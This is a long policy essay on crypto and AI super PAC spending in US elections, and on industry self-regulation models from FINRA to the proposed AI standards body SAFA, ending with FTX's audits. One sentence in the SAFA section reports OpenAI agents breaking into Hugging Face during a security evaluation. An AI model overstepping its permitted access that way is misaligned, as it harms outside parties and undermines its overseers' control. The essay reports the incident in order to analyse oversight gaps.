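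The team's earlier study of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the 2008 crisis, had a better design. It followed Democrats who had voted for the act and later had chances to weaken it, so each member's original position was on record. Each additional $100,000 from the financial industry was associated with a 13.9 per cent increase in the odds that a member would vote to weaken the act.

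*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the results, donations had no significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. Most of these studies covered donations from ordinary political committees, which face legal limits, rather than spending by super PACs, which can put $40 million into one race.

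Election spending can also fail earlier, by not changing how people vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, pooled 49 field experiments, most of them on canvassing, calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. They found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries, where voters cannot simply go by party.

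The 2024 election appears to have converted few House Democrats on market structure. In May 2024, 71 House Democrats voted for FIT21, a bill much like the CLARITY Act. Fourteen months later, after $130 million in election spending, 78 voted for CLARITY. This comparison doesn't rule out an earlier effect, because Fairshake had already raised most of its money and attacked Porter by May 2024. The larger changes were in the White House, which stopped opposing such bills, and in the Senate, where Republicans replaced a Democratic majority that had let FIT21 die.

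Bank opposition also helps explain why GENIUS passed and CLARITY stalled. The ban on stablecoin interest had removed most of the banks' opposition to GENIUS, but three Republicans sided with the banks on CLARITY. Crypto money had its best result when no comparably rich industry opposed the bill.

### The 2026 midterms

Crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the 2026 elections. Crypto groups spent $170.5 million across 100 seats, and AI groups spent $79 million across 68. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, although crypto groups spent $125.5 million helping Republicans and only $45 million helping Democrats. AI groups spent $50.2 million of their total helping Democrats.

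Brown ran again in Ohio, for the seat that JD Vance had left to become vice president. Crypto groups spent $64 million on the race, about $40 million of it for the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and $24 million against Brown (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). Brown won decisively, although the industry had spent more to defeat him than in 2024, when he lost. He faced a different opponent this time, but the changed national mood is the simpler explanation for both results.

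Other allies also lost, including Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets and was defeated despite $1.9 million in crypto support. In Illinois, Juliana Stratton won a Senate seat despite $10 million of attacks in the primary. Fairshake's best general-election result was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn and the Republican senator Pete Ricketts kept his seat. Osborn had spoken well of crypto, but Ricketts sat on the Banking Committee and had voted for the CLARITY Act.

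The industry did better in primaries. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries, and $30.8 million of that backed winners, including Andy Barr, who will be a senator for Kentucky. This fits Kalla and Broockman's results, although nobody knows how many of these candidates would have won without the spending.

The AI groups' most expensive contest was also a primary, held in June for a safe Democratic seat in New York City. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future, which opposes stricter AI rules, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First, which wants stronger rules, spent about $15 million for him (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

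Both networks could call the result a failure. Public First lost despite spending nearly twice as much as its rival. Leading the Future removed an opponent, but the winner also supported AI safety. Bot Mutiny noted that Bores thought the spending had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

Leading the Future was more cautious after that, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge linked this to public anger over data centres and fears about jobs.

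The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two of Leading the Future's super PACs backed the Republican Darline Graham. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million from the primary runoff onwards. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Ads that didn't mention crypto had worked for that industry when few voters cared about the subject, but Andrews could use AI against Graham because South Carolina voters already cared about it.

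### Fairshake's 92 per cent

After the election a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White sorted the same spending by how close each race was expected to be:

| What the count includes | Result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All races, by Fairshake's count | 86 of 93 | 92% |
| All races, by White's count | 84 of 92 | 91% |
| Races where Fairshake's candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
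| Competitive races | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Dollars that went to winners | About half of $154.5 million | About 50% |

The two tallies differ by only one race and two wins. Fairshake's claimed win rate is accurate, but it mainly reflects how many safe races the network chose to enter. Four in five of its races had a favourite, and it backed the favourite each time. A super PAC that bought $1,000 of ads for the favourite in every safe seat could claim a win rate near 100 per cent without affecting any result.

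Fairshake won ten of the 18 competitive races. If each race were a coin toss, it would have won at least ten about two times in five. The money may still have helped, since most of it backed Republicans in a bad year for Republicans, and they might have lost by more without it. But these results are not evidence that Fairshake can decide a close race. By the morning after the vote, it had also won three of the six House races on which it spent $1 million or more, according to Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*.

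Interpreting a super PAC's win rate requires knowing how many races were competitive, how many of those the group won, and what share of its money was spent on losing candidates. Journalists who repeat the rate without these figures help the super PAC advertise. All three can be worked out from public reports and published race ratings.

### What frightens lawmakers

The crypto industry gives a more favorable account of the midterms. Fairshake's spokesman, Geoff Vetter, took credit for Ricketts's victory and said members of Congress could choose to "protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress". Stuart Alderoty, Ripple's chief lawyer, said before the results that crypto's position compared with two years earlier was "night and day". He had some grounds for saying so, since the SEC has abandoned most of its fight against the industry, stablecoins have a federal law, and Democrats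 cannot repeal that law while Trump can veto the bill. The crypto super PACs also had about $260 million, so they kept a large sum for 2028.

Eth had argued that the money works mainly through fear. When voters ignore a subject, legislators lose almost nothing by giving way to the industry but risk a well-funded campaign against them if they resist. After Brown's defeat in 2024, other members could see that risk even if Fairshake spent nothing against them. One crypto advocate told Mueller that the aim was to build a "mystique" that would make politicians afraid to cross the industry. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said after the election that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

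Eth overstated the result when he wrote in 2025 that there were basically no anti-crypto members left in Congress. That July, 110 House Democrats voted against the GENIUS Act. Commenters on LessWrong argued that if $100 million could dominate Congress, other industries would have done the same long ago, because the sum is small for them. One commenter replied that Fairshake's staff may have been unusually skilled.

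The Senate's September vote on the CLARITY Act was a better test of whether members feared the industry than any election, because they knew what it wanted and what it might do to them in November. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), which is strongly critical of the industry, reports that no Democratic senator voted to advance the bill, despite regular threats to repeat what the industry had done in Ohio. Even Jon Ossoff, who faced re-election in closely divided Georgia, voted no. Trump's profits had given Democrats a reason to oppose the bill that they could explain to voters, so Eth's condition that voters don't care no longer held.

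The spending also gave the industry reason to fear politicians. Noosphere's *The Crypto Industrys Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* (2026) warned in March that Democrats would be much less willing to help an industry that had spent millions to defeat them. Crypto companies now face possible investigations by those Democrats. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reported in May that Republicans were furious with Fairshake for holding back its $165 million just after they had moved the CLARITY Act out of committee. Their complaint suggests that some of them saw the money as a return for their votes, even if nobody had promised it.

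### Money on both sides of AI regulation

Nearly all crypto super PAC money pushed for friendlier rules, but AI money supports both sides. A legislator who votes for strict AI rules may therefore be following donors as much as one who votes against them. In Colorado, Public First's network spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, and his Democratic opponent, Manny Rutinel, won. A group funded by Chris Larsen, a founder of the crypto company Ripple, also spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary. Larsen wants tighter AI regulation, so a donor's industry is a poor guide to the rules the donor wants.

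Public First called the midterms a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Public First's own record was mixed. Besides backing Bores, it had spent $960,000 supporting the Republican Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, and he lost in November. Most Republicans whom either camp supported in close races lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that voters were angry about data centres. Support for AI regulation is hard to separate from that anger or from the general swing to Democrats.

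Rival money makes threats less credible. A legislator who angers Leading the Future can hope that Public First will pay for a defence, as it did for Bores, whereas Brown had no crypto donors on his side in 2024. But OpenAI's president is among the main donors to one network and Anthropic to the other, so a policy that suits both companies may have no well-funded opponent. Examples include the standards authority that they plan with Google, and rules that they already meet and smaller developers do not. In the crypto fight, banks had the money and motive to object, but AI has no obvious equivalent on those questions.

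### Did the vote follow the money?

A donation and a friendly vote are not enough to show influence, because the money may have rewarded a member who already agreed. It is more useful to compare the member's earliest position on the subject with their position after the first large donation or ad. For crypto, the House vote on FIT21 in May 2024 is a good starting point. A member who opposed that bill but supported the CLARITY Act in July 2025 should have to explain the change if crypto money arrived in between. A member who supported both probably already favored the industry.

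The next step is to find similar members who got little or no money, preferably from the same party, with a similar voting record and a similar district. If they changed position in the same way, the cause was probably something they shared, such as a new president or a request from party leaders. If only the members who got money changed position, it is much more likely that the money influenced them. A vote against both the party's leaders and clear opinion in the district also deserves more attention than a vote that either could explain.

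In 2026 the crypto groups spent about $1 million on each of three Democrats who had voted for GENIUS and CLARITY the year before: Janelle Bynum of Oregon, Steven Horsford of Nevada and Derek Tran of California. Forecasters rated all three seats safe or likely Democratic. This spending could not have caused the members' votes unless they expected it, but before the next crypto vote every other member can see what such votes may bring.

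For AI, the earliest useful record is the Senate's vote of 1 July 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. It came a month before Leading the Future launched, so it shows where senators stood before either AI network had spent anything. The vote is a rough measure of their views, because some supporters of the ban joined the 99 to 1 majority once the ban was certain to fail. Amendments, public letters and statements from that summer will show more about a particular senator. The House had passed the ban inside a budget bill, so a yes vote there is weak evidence of a member's view of AI.

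Some influence never shows up in a recorded vote. A member may drop an amendment, stay silent at a hearing or let a bill die in committee simply because a consultant predicted an attack. A reporter can compare a bill's drafts and ask who requested each change, or ask former staff whether a super PAC came up when the member decided. Ferguson and colleagues add that agencies often settle a law's crucial details long after it passes, when they write technical rules with little public attention. Tracing influence on the GENIUS Act therefore requires following the comments and meetings on the stablecoin rules as closely as the votes.

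## Testing an industry's plan to regulate itself

An industry that wants to avoid a fight over a rule in Congress can offer to write and enforce the rule itself. Officials have good reasons to accept, since the industry pays and its people understand the business. It helps to judge such an offer by asking what would happen to a member that refused to obey. Most recent plans are modeled on FINRA, which can put a disobedient broker out of business.

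### How FINRA gets its force

Congress created the SEC in 1934 and soon concluded that the agency was too small to supervise the many brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges. Congress said direct regulation would require a "large increase in the expenditure of public funds" (quoted in FINRA's 2017 testimony). The Maloney Act of 1938 therefore let brokers form associations to supervise their own members under SEC oversight. One association registered in 1939 and took the name FINRA after a merger in 2007.

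Anyone who wants to run a brokerage must join FINRA, as InvestmentNews' *Finra* (2017) explains, and its power starts with this requirement. Until 1983 a broker could choose direct SEC supervision instead, but Congress ended that option, so a firm that dislikes a FINRA rule can't resign and keep dealing with the public.

In return, Congress limited the association's power over members who have to belong to it. Under the U.S. Code, any registered broker may join, members must have a fair say in choosing directors, and at least one director must represent investors and the companies that issue securities. The SEC decides whether such an association may register.

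FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, told a House subcommittee in December 2023 that FINRA files every proposed rule with the SEC, the public can comment, and most rules need the SEC's approval (Cook 2023, *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Capital Markets*). The SEC also carries out about 40 inspections and reviews of FINRA each year, and Congress's auditors check the SEC's oversight at least every three years.

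The U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* requires an inspection of each new broker within six months of registration. After that, FINRA regularly examines its members (close to 3,400 in 2023) and can demand records and answers. A broker who refuses to answer usually loses the right to work in the industry, so hiding records is about as damaging to the broker as whatever they contain. FINRA can also fine a firm, order it to repay customers or expel it. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

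Members' fees pay for most of FINRA's work, and FINRA must file any new fee with the SEC. A regulator that relied on fines would have a reason to look for offences, so FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* states that the operating budget assumes no income from fines and that staff pay does not depend on them. Most of FINRA's governors come from outside the industry.

The system has well-known gaps. Cook told the subcommittee that FINRA does not regulate brokers' affiliates. A similar limit mattered in Bernard Madoff's case. FINRA and its predecessor examined his brokerage for years while he ran an enormous fraud through the same company's investment-advice business, which FINRA later said was outside its jurisdiction. The SEC did have authority over that business and also missed the fraud. A FINRA for crypto would have had the same trouble with Alameda, but its examiners could have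 asked FTX where customers' assets were, and the loans would have shown up on the exchange's side.

The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, called FINRA "neither a true self-regulatory organization nor a government agency" and largely unaccountable to either the industry or the public. FINRA ordered ten fines of $1 million or more in 2025, down from 15 the year before, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. The drop could mean that FINRA has become too lenient, but it could also mean that firms behaved better or settled their problems earlier.

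### Two American crypto bodies and a Japanese one

In March 2018 Cameron Winklevoss, who owns the exchange Gemini with his twin brother, proposed a Virtual Commodity Association, a non-profit through which exchanges and custodians of tokens such as Bitcoin would regulate themselves. Brian Quintenz, then a CFTC commissioner, had been encouraging exchanges to form such a body and praised the plan. By August three more exchanges, Bitstamp, Bittrex and the American arm of bitFlyer, had joined Gemini in a working group led by a former New York state regulator.

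The association never became a working regulator. Even if it had, it would have lacked FINRA's most important advantage, mandatory membership, because no federal law would have required spot exchanges to join. The exchanges that most needed supervision would have been the least likely to volunteer.

Coinbase, Kraken and several other firms started the Crypto Rating Council in September 2019 for a narrower purpose, which was to score tokens from 1 to 5 by how closely they resembled securities, with 5 the closest. The scores were the members' own opinion and were not binding, even on members. XRP, the token associated with Ripple, scored 4, but Coinbase kept listing it until the SEC sued Ripple more than a year later. A judge later ruled that sales of XRP on exchanges were not securities sales, so the score may have been too high. Even so, an exchange that had helped write the test could ignore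 its results without any consequence. The council also did not look at how exchanges held customers' assets.

Japan got much further with self-regulation. In January 2018 hackers stole tokens worth about $530 million from the exchange Coincheck, which had kept them in a wallet connected to the internet. The law let Coincheck operate while it waited for the Financial Services Agency (FSA), the national regulator, to decide on its registration. Two rival trade groups had failed to agree on a single self-regulator, but within a few months of the hack the 16 registered exchanges formed the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association.

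In June 2018 the FSA ordered several exchanges to improve their controls, and two executives whose exchanges received orders resigned as vice-presidents of the new association. The FSA still recognised the association as a self-regulatory organisation that October. The association vetted new tokens and limited the share of customers' holdings that an exchange could keep online. A later change in the law let the FSA refuse to register an exchange that neither belonged to the association nor had equivalent rules of its own, which made membership close to compulsory.

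In 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that the FSA had repeatedly criticised the association. The regulator was unhappy with the association's slow work on money-laundering rules, and could not tell how its board reached decisions or what its directors were responsible for. Exchanges also complained, because the association took months to approve tokens.

The FSA could see the association's faults and order it to correct them, so those faults do not prove that self-regulation failed in Japan. Nobody had that power over the Crypto Rating Council. The strictest duties on customers' assets, which later helped FTX Japan's customers, came from statute and did not depend on the association's competence.

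### FTX's standards of October 2022

On 19 October 2022, just over three weeks before FTX went bankrupt, Bankman-Fried published *Possible Digital Asset Industry Standards*. He presented it as a draft that the industry could adopt while it waited for federal regulation. It covered seven subjects:

| Subject | What he proposed | Who would carry the main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Let people send tokens freely unless the receiving address is on a shared list of sanctioned ones | Exchanges and other intermediaries |
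| Hacks | Let a hacker who returns the money keep 5 per cent or $5 million, whichever is less, if customers get everything back | Hackers and the projects they attack |
| Listing tokens | Check each token against the legal test for a security before listing it | Exchanges |
| Tokenised shares | Find a lawful way to trade tokens that stand for company shares | Exchanges, issuers and regulators |
| Customer protection | Give clear disclosures, and test customers' knowledge instead of their wealth before they buy risky products | Exchanges |
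| Decentralised finance | Leave code and validators alone, but consider licences for websites that offer trading to the American public | Website operators |
| Stablecoins | Require full reserves and outside checks on them | Stablecoin issuers |

None of these clauses dealt with an exchange lending customers' assets to an affiliate, keeping those assets separate from its own, having an owner who also ran a trading firm, or using a token the exchange had issued itself as collateral. The customer-protection clause came closest, but a customer could have read every disclosure and passed every knowledge test without learning that Alameda had already borrowed billions from FTX.

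In the stablecoin clause, Bankman-Fried recognized that a company promising to redeem a token for a dollar should have to show that it had the dollar. A balance at FTX was the same sort of promise, but he proposed no equivalent check for exchanges. The omission is harder to excuse because he saw the need for such a check on stablecoins.

He had, however, addressed custody elsewhere. In February 2022 FTX published separate principles on investor protection and stated that, as a general rule, it segregated customers' assets. The CFTC later quoted that statement in its lawsuit as one of the lies. The October paper therefore omitted the subject on which FTX had already made a false promise. There is no way to know whether he left it out deliberately.

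Most of the attention the paper received went to a real policy disagreement over decentralised finance and sanctions. Erik Voorhees, who founded the exchange ShapeShift, attacked the paper as a surrender of the industry's principles and debated Bankman-Fried on a podcast at the end of October.

A better way to read the paper, which required no inside information, was to list the ways an exchange can hurt its customers and look for a clause on each. The paper covered theft by outsiders, unlawful listings and poor disclosure, but not theft by the exchange itself. Even a perfect clause on that would have had no inspector to check compliance, because the paper proposed standards without a body to enforce them.

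### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers formed their first joint body in July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Its aims were to advance safety research, develop methods for evaluating models and build a public library of good practice, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI* reports that prospective members must show a strong commitment to safety in their frontier models, and that the four founders took charge of the charter, governance and funding.

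The forum has published technical papers, and its members have agreed to share information about threats. It doesn't inspect or penalise members, and it never claimed to be a regulator. It is closer to the Crypto Rating Council than to FINRA, but unlike the council's work, its work can be useful to people outside the industry. For example, a good method for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon is as valuable to a government as to a company.

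### The federal plan of July 2026

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, a regulator much closer to FINRA looked possible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking would have helped set the standards, alongside the developers. The developers wanted something more predictable than June's export controls on Anthropic's models.

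The plan resembled the one that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had just published. Nguyen and colleagues write that developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. A board of independent technical experts would oversee the reviews, and the federal government would oversee the body. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea.

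Bloomberg's sources could not say what tests the administration had in mind, who would pay for them, or what the SEC would do. The SEC was an odd choice, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies at the time and the agency's staff know accounts and disclosure far better than machine learning. The choice makes more sense as an attempt to copy FINRA's legal structure than as a search for the best supervisor for AI.

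The plan then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li Jia's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up an AI Safety Organisation*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. Their opposition could easily explain the order's lack of support. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

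FTX wanted the government to act and lobbied it to choose a friendly agency. In the AI case, three companies asked for a supervised body, two others objected, and the government asked the three to write the first draft. The companies may later be accused of writing their own rules, but they started at the White House's request.

### SAFA

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December, the companies had not announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members.

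Li gives the fullest list of what the working group had in mind. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also turn each developer's existing promises into specific practices, and certify auditors and the firms they work for. On that timetable, the certificates may come late for the companies in the Accord, which have promised to hire auditors by 31 December.

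The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, though some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up. Others might reasonably ask why three very rich companies would build a second testing body instead of lobbying Congress to fund the first. A private body can hire faster and pay more, but it doesn't answer to the public as CAISI does.

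Membership was also open. SAFA would set the threshold for which models count as frontier models and therefore need evaluation. The group did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hold most of the votes when SAFA sets that threshold, they will decide which competitors have to meet their standards.

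People discussed for chief executive, chair or scientific adviser included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet contacted some of these people. The Chinese financial site JRJ (2026) reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz before becoming a senior White House adviser on AI in January 2025. He left the government at the end of June, planning to start an AI policy institution outside government (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*).

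Krishnan would know the officials who might one day supervise SAFA, which is useful for a body that hopes for legal backing. But he would be dealing with people who were his colleagues a few months earlier, and before that he worked for one of the industry's largest investors. Rice or Prabhakar would raise fewer such questions. Nobody has reported who can dismiss the chief executive, which probably matters more than who gets the job.

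The test that exposed the gap in FTX's standards also applies to this list of tasks. Frontier developers can cause harm before they release anything. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Testing before release would not necessarily have caught this, because the agents were already running inside the company. Incident rules could cover it if SAFA wrote them to include models in internal use. A rule on what developers must do before running powerful agents internally would help more, but the reported list does not clearly include one.

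This is how the seven bodies compare, with the July 2026 row combining Hassabis's version and the administration's:

| Body | Must firms join? | Is the board independent? | Can it inspect? | Can it penalise? | Who pays? | Can a public agency overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Yes | Mostly; public governors are the majority | Yes | Yes, up to expulsion | Members, through fees filed with the SEC | Yes, the SEC |
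| Virtual Commodity Association (2018) | No | Never settled | Never began | Never began | Members | No |
| Crypto Rating Council | No | No | No | No | Members | No |
| Japan's exchange association | In effect, yes | Partly; exchange executives held senior posts | Yes | Yes | Members | Yes, the FSA |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | No | No | No | Members | No |
| Federal plan, July 2026 | Later, as a condition of release | Yes, as proposed | Yes, before release | Unclear | Mostly industry | Yes, the SEC |
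| SAFA | Undecided | Undecided | Outside tests; its own under discussion | Nothing announced | Not announced; probably industry | No |

SAFA could still improve on several of these points, since the companies have not finished designing it. They can appoint independent directors and give inspectors wide access. They cannot change the last column themselves, because only Congress, or an agency acting under existing law, can give a public agency the power to overrule their body.

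### Does the government know enough to do it instead?

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law sets out the supporters' case, which rests on expertise, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The government has few AI specialists compared with the developers, and it makes rules slowly or, when it hurries, arbitrarily. The science of testing models needs more investment than government institutions can easily manage. Other countries may also accept an independent evaluator more readily than an arm of the US government.

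Hassabis also argues that only the industry is likely to pay for enough computing power and top technical staff. FINRA's example supports his point. In 2017 it had more than 3,000 employees and about $1.6 billion in reserves, and it runs without taxpayers' money.

A voluntary body can work well without FINRA's legal powers. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends engineers to inspect plants and grades the plants confidentially. The grades affect what plants pay for insurance, and the utilities know that an accident at one plant could shut down the others. AI developers have some of that shared interest, because a disaster at one company would bring strict rules for all. But the utilities also had a federal regulator that could close a plant, and they rarely competed for customers,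 whereas frontier AI developers are racing each other.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues that self-regulation cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's history supports this. Brokers obey it because federal law makes them join, and the SEC can correct it. The two bodies in the table with power over their members, FINRA and the Japanese association, are both backed by a government agency. Steele's argument is weaker as a case against having SAFA at all. A private standards body could do useful technical work for years before Congress acts, as long as nobody treats it as a reason for Congress not to act.

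Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a danger by creating a new institution, whether or not it solves the problem. Nick Clegg, formerly of Meta, and Bill Gates have criticised the idea that the industry can police itself.

Nguyen and colleagues, who include former AI officials from the NSA and the federal standards institute, fall between these camps. They think a body modelled on FINRA could work if its designers first deal with several problems. Companies now decide, release by release, what outside testers may see, usually under non-disclosure agreements, so an independent board could do little without guaranteed access. Some test results would be national secrets, a problem FINRA has never had. A body with early access to every leading model would also be an obvious target for spies.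 Finally, they doubt that allies in Europe and Asia would accept an American, industry-funded body as an international authority, contrary to the forecast in Frazier's abstract.

Their first condition is to keep the writing of safety standards, the shared testing equipment and the evaluation of models separate in structure and funding. The industry could pay for the equipment, but "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence the standards. This is stricter than the arrangement at FINRA, whose members pay for the writing of its rules. Their reason comes from the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and gave high ratings to mortgage securities that failed in 2008. Under this condition, SAFA as reported could run the tests or build the tools, but someone else would have to decide what counts as safe.

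### The constitutional problem

A private body that can shut down a company has something like government power. Under the private non-delegation doctrine, American courts let Congress give government power to a private body only if a public agency stays in control of how the body uses it.

FINRA recently lost part of a case on this point, after it tried to expel a broker called Alpine Securities over alleged improper fees. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case, because the broker would otherwise lose its business before any public official had looked at it (Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) quotes the ruling). In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's wider challenge, which leaves FINRA's structure intact for now but open to future challenges, according to Venable's *Supreme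 Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). The same day, FINRA asked the SEC to approve a rule giving firms that face certain sanctions more time to seek SEC review (Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025)).

In a newer example, Congress approved a private authority in 2020 to write safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing, with the Federal Trade Commission reviewing them. An appeals court held in November 2022 that the arrangement was unconstitutional because the commission could not change the rules itself. Congress gave the commission that power the following month.

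Frazier calls the argument for delegating to private experts serious but incomplete, partly because of barriers like these. As long as SAFA is voluntary, the non-delegation doctrine should hardly matter, but any member can leave. If Congress makes membership compulsory, a public agency must be able to review SAFA's decisions and probably change its rules. To overrule SAFA sensibly on whether a model is too dangerous to release, the agency would need many of the specialists whose absence from government was the reason for delegating. Self-regulation can reduce the number of experts the government needs, as FINRA does for the SEC, but not to a handful.

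### Keeping competitors out

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in September that the leading American developers were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but said "the dispute is over who writes them". Others share the worry on behalf of open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify. A standard could require developers to monitor users or withdraw faulty models, which OpenAI could do but a developer that had already released its weights could not.

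Gomez's company competes with the three firms, so he also has an interest, as CME did when it opposed FTX's clearing plan. Some exclusion may also be justified. If a model can do serious damage and its developer cannot recall it, a strict test before release is sensible even though it burdens open-weight developers most. A fair body would have to show that a standard is based on the danger a model poses, and apply it equally to its founders' closed models.

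Compulsory membership makes this problem worse in one way, but it also gives small firms some protection. FINRA had about 3,700 member firms in 2017 and more than 3,200 in recent figures, and the Heritage Foundation argued in 2017 that FINRA's rules had played a key role in the decline of small brokers. Mergers and cheaper online trading probably explain some of the decline. But a small broker has a legal right to join and a vote in choosing directors, and the SEC must consider its objections before most rules take effect.

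A small AI developer would have none of those rights in SAFA unless the founders chose to grant them. It could sue under antitrust law, which limits what competitors may do together. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against an exchange that had made its members cut their private telephone lines to a non-member broker without giving him a reason or a hearing. The ruling came four years after the exchange ordered the lines cut, and a start-up would probably not survive that long to collect damages.

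## Testing the audits a firm points to

An unregulated firm can still cite an outsider's judgment to lawmakers as evidence that it is sound. In 2022 FTX could point to clean opinions from two audit firms, a published figure for its insurance fund, and an executive's claim that federal deposit insurance covered money at its American exchange. An audit firm gives a clean opinion when it concludes that a company's accounts present its finances fairly under the accounting rules.

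### What FTX's assurances were worth

Prager Metis was one of FTX's two auditors, as Thomson Reuters' *Prager Metis Settles SEC Charges for Faulty FTX Audits* noted. It audited the companies behind FTX.com, while Armanino audited FTX US. John Ray, who took over FTX in the bankruptcy, could find no audited accounts for Alameda. Bankman-Fried could therefore hide a problem from the auditors by moving it there. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, testified that this happened in 2021, after a trader exploited the exchange's margin rules and caused it to lose hundreds of millions of dollars. Alameda took over the loss because investors saw FTX's accounts but not Alameda's.

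According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2024) against Prager Metis, FTX had failed to find a willing auditor before Bankman-Fried met one of the firm's partners in January 2021. FTX wanted a report by April. Other partners warned that the firm had too little experience with crypto exchanges and that FTX had almost no internal accounting. The partner went ahead, admitting that staffing would be "somewhat on the fly". He later said he had thought customers' dollars went straight "into the blockchain", but FTX had given his team documents that told customers to wire dollars to Alameda's bank accounts. The team's audit plan did not cover whether Alameda kept this money apart from its own. FTX also left customers' cash and tokens off its balance sheet, so the accounts did little to show whether customers' money was safe.

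The second audit covered 2021, when Alameda's debt to FTX rose from nothing to $1.2 billion, about 44 per cent of FTX's assets. The records included two transfers of exactly $400 million to an Alameda bank account. As evidence for the debt, the auditors accepted management's explanation and a one-page confirmation that Bankman-Fried signed on Alameda's behalf on 2 April 2022. FTX issued its accounts the same day, with a clean audit opinion.

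Prager Metis agreed to pay $745,000 over the FTX audits without admitting or denying the charges (SEC, 2024). The partner, Francis Decker, accepted a two-year suspension in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Hands FTX Auditor Two-Year Suspension Over ‘Negligent’ Work* (2026). He also did not admit or deny the findings. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative Proceedings* (2026), nobody had finalised the file for either audit when FTX collapsed. The firm had been registered since 2003 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors. But the PCAOB inspects audits of public companies and brokers, and FTX was neither.

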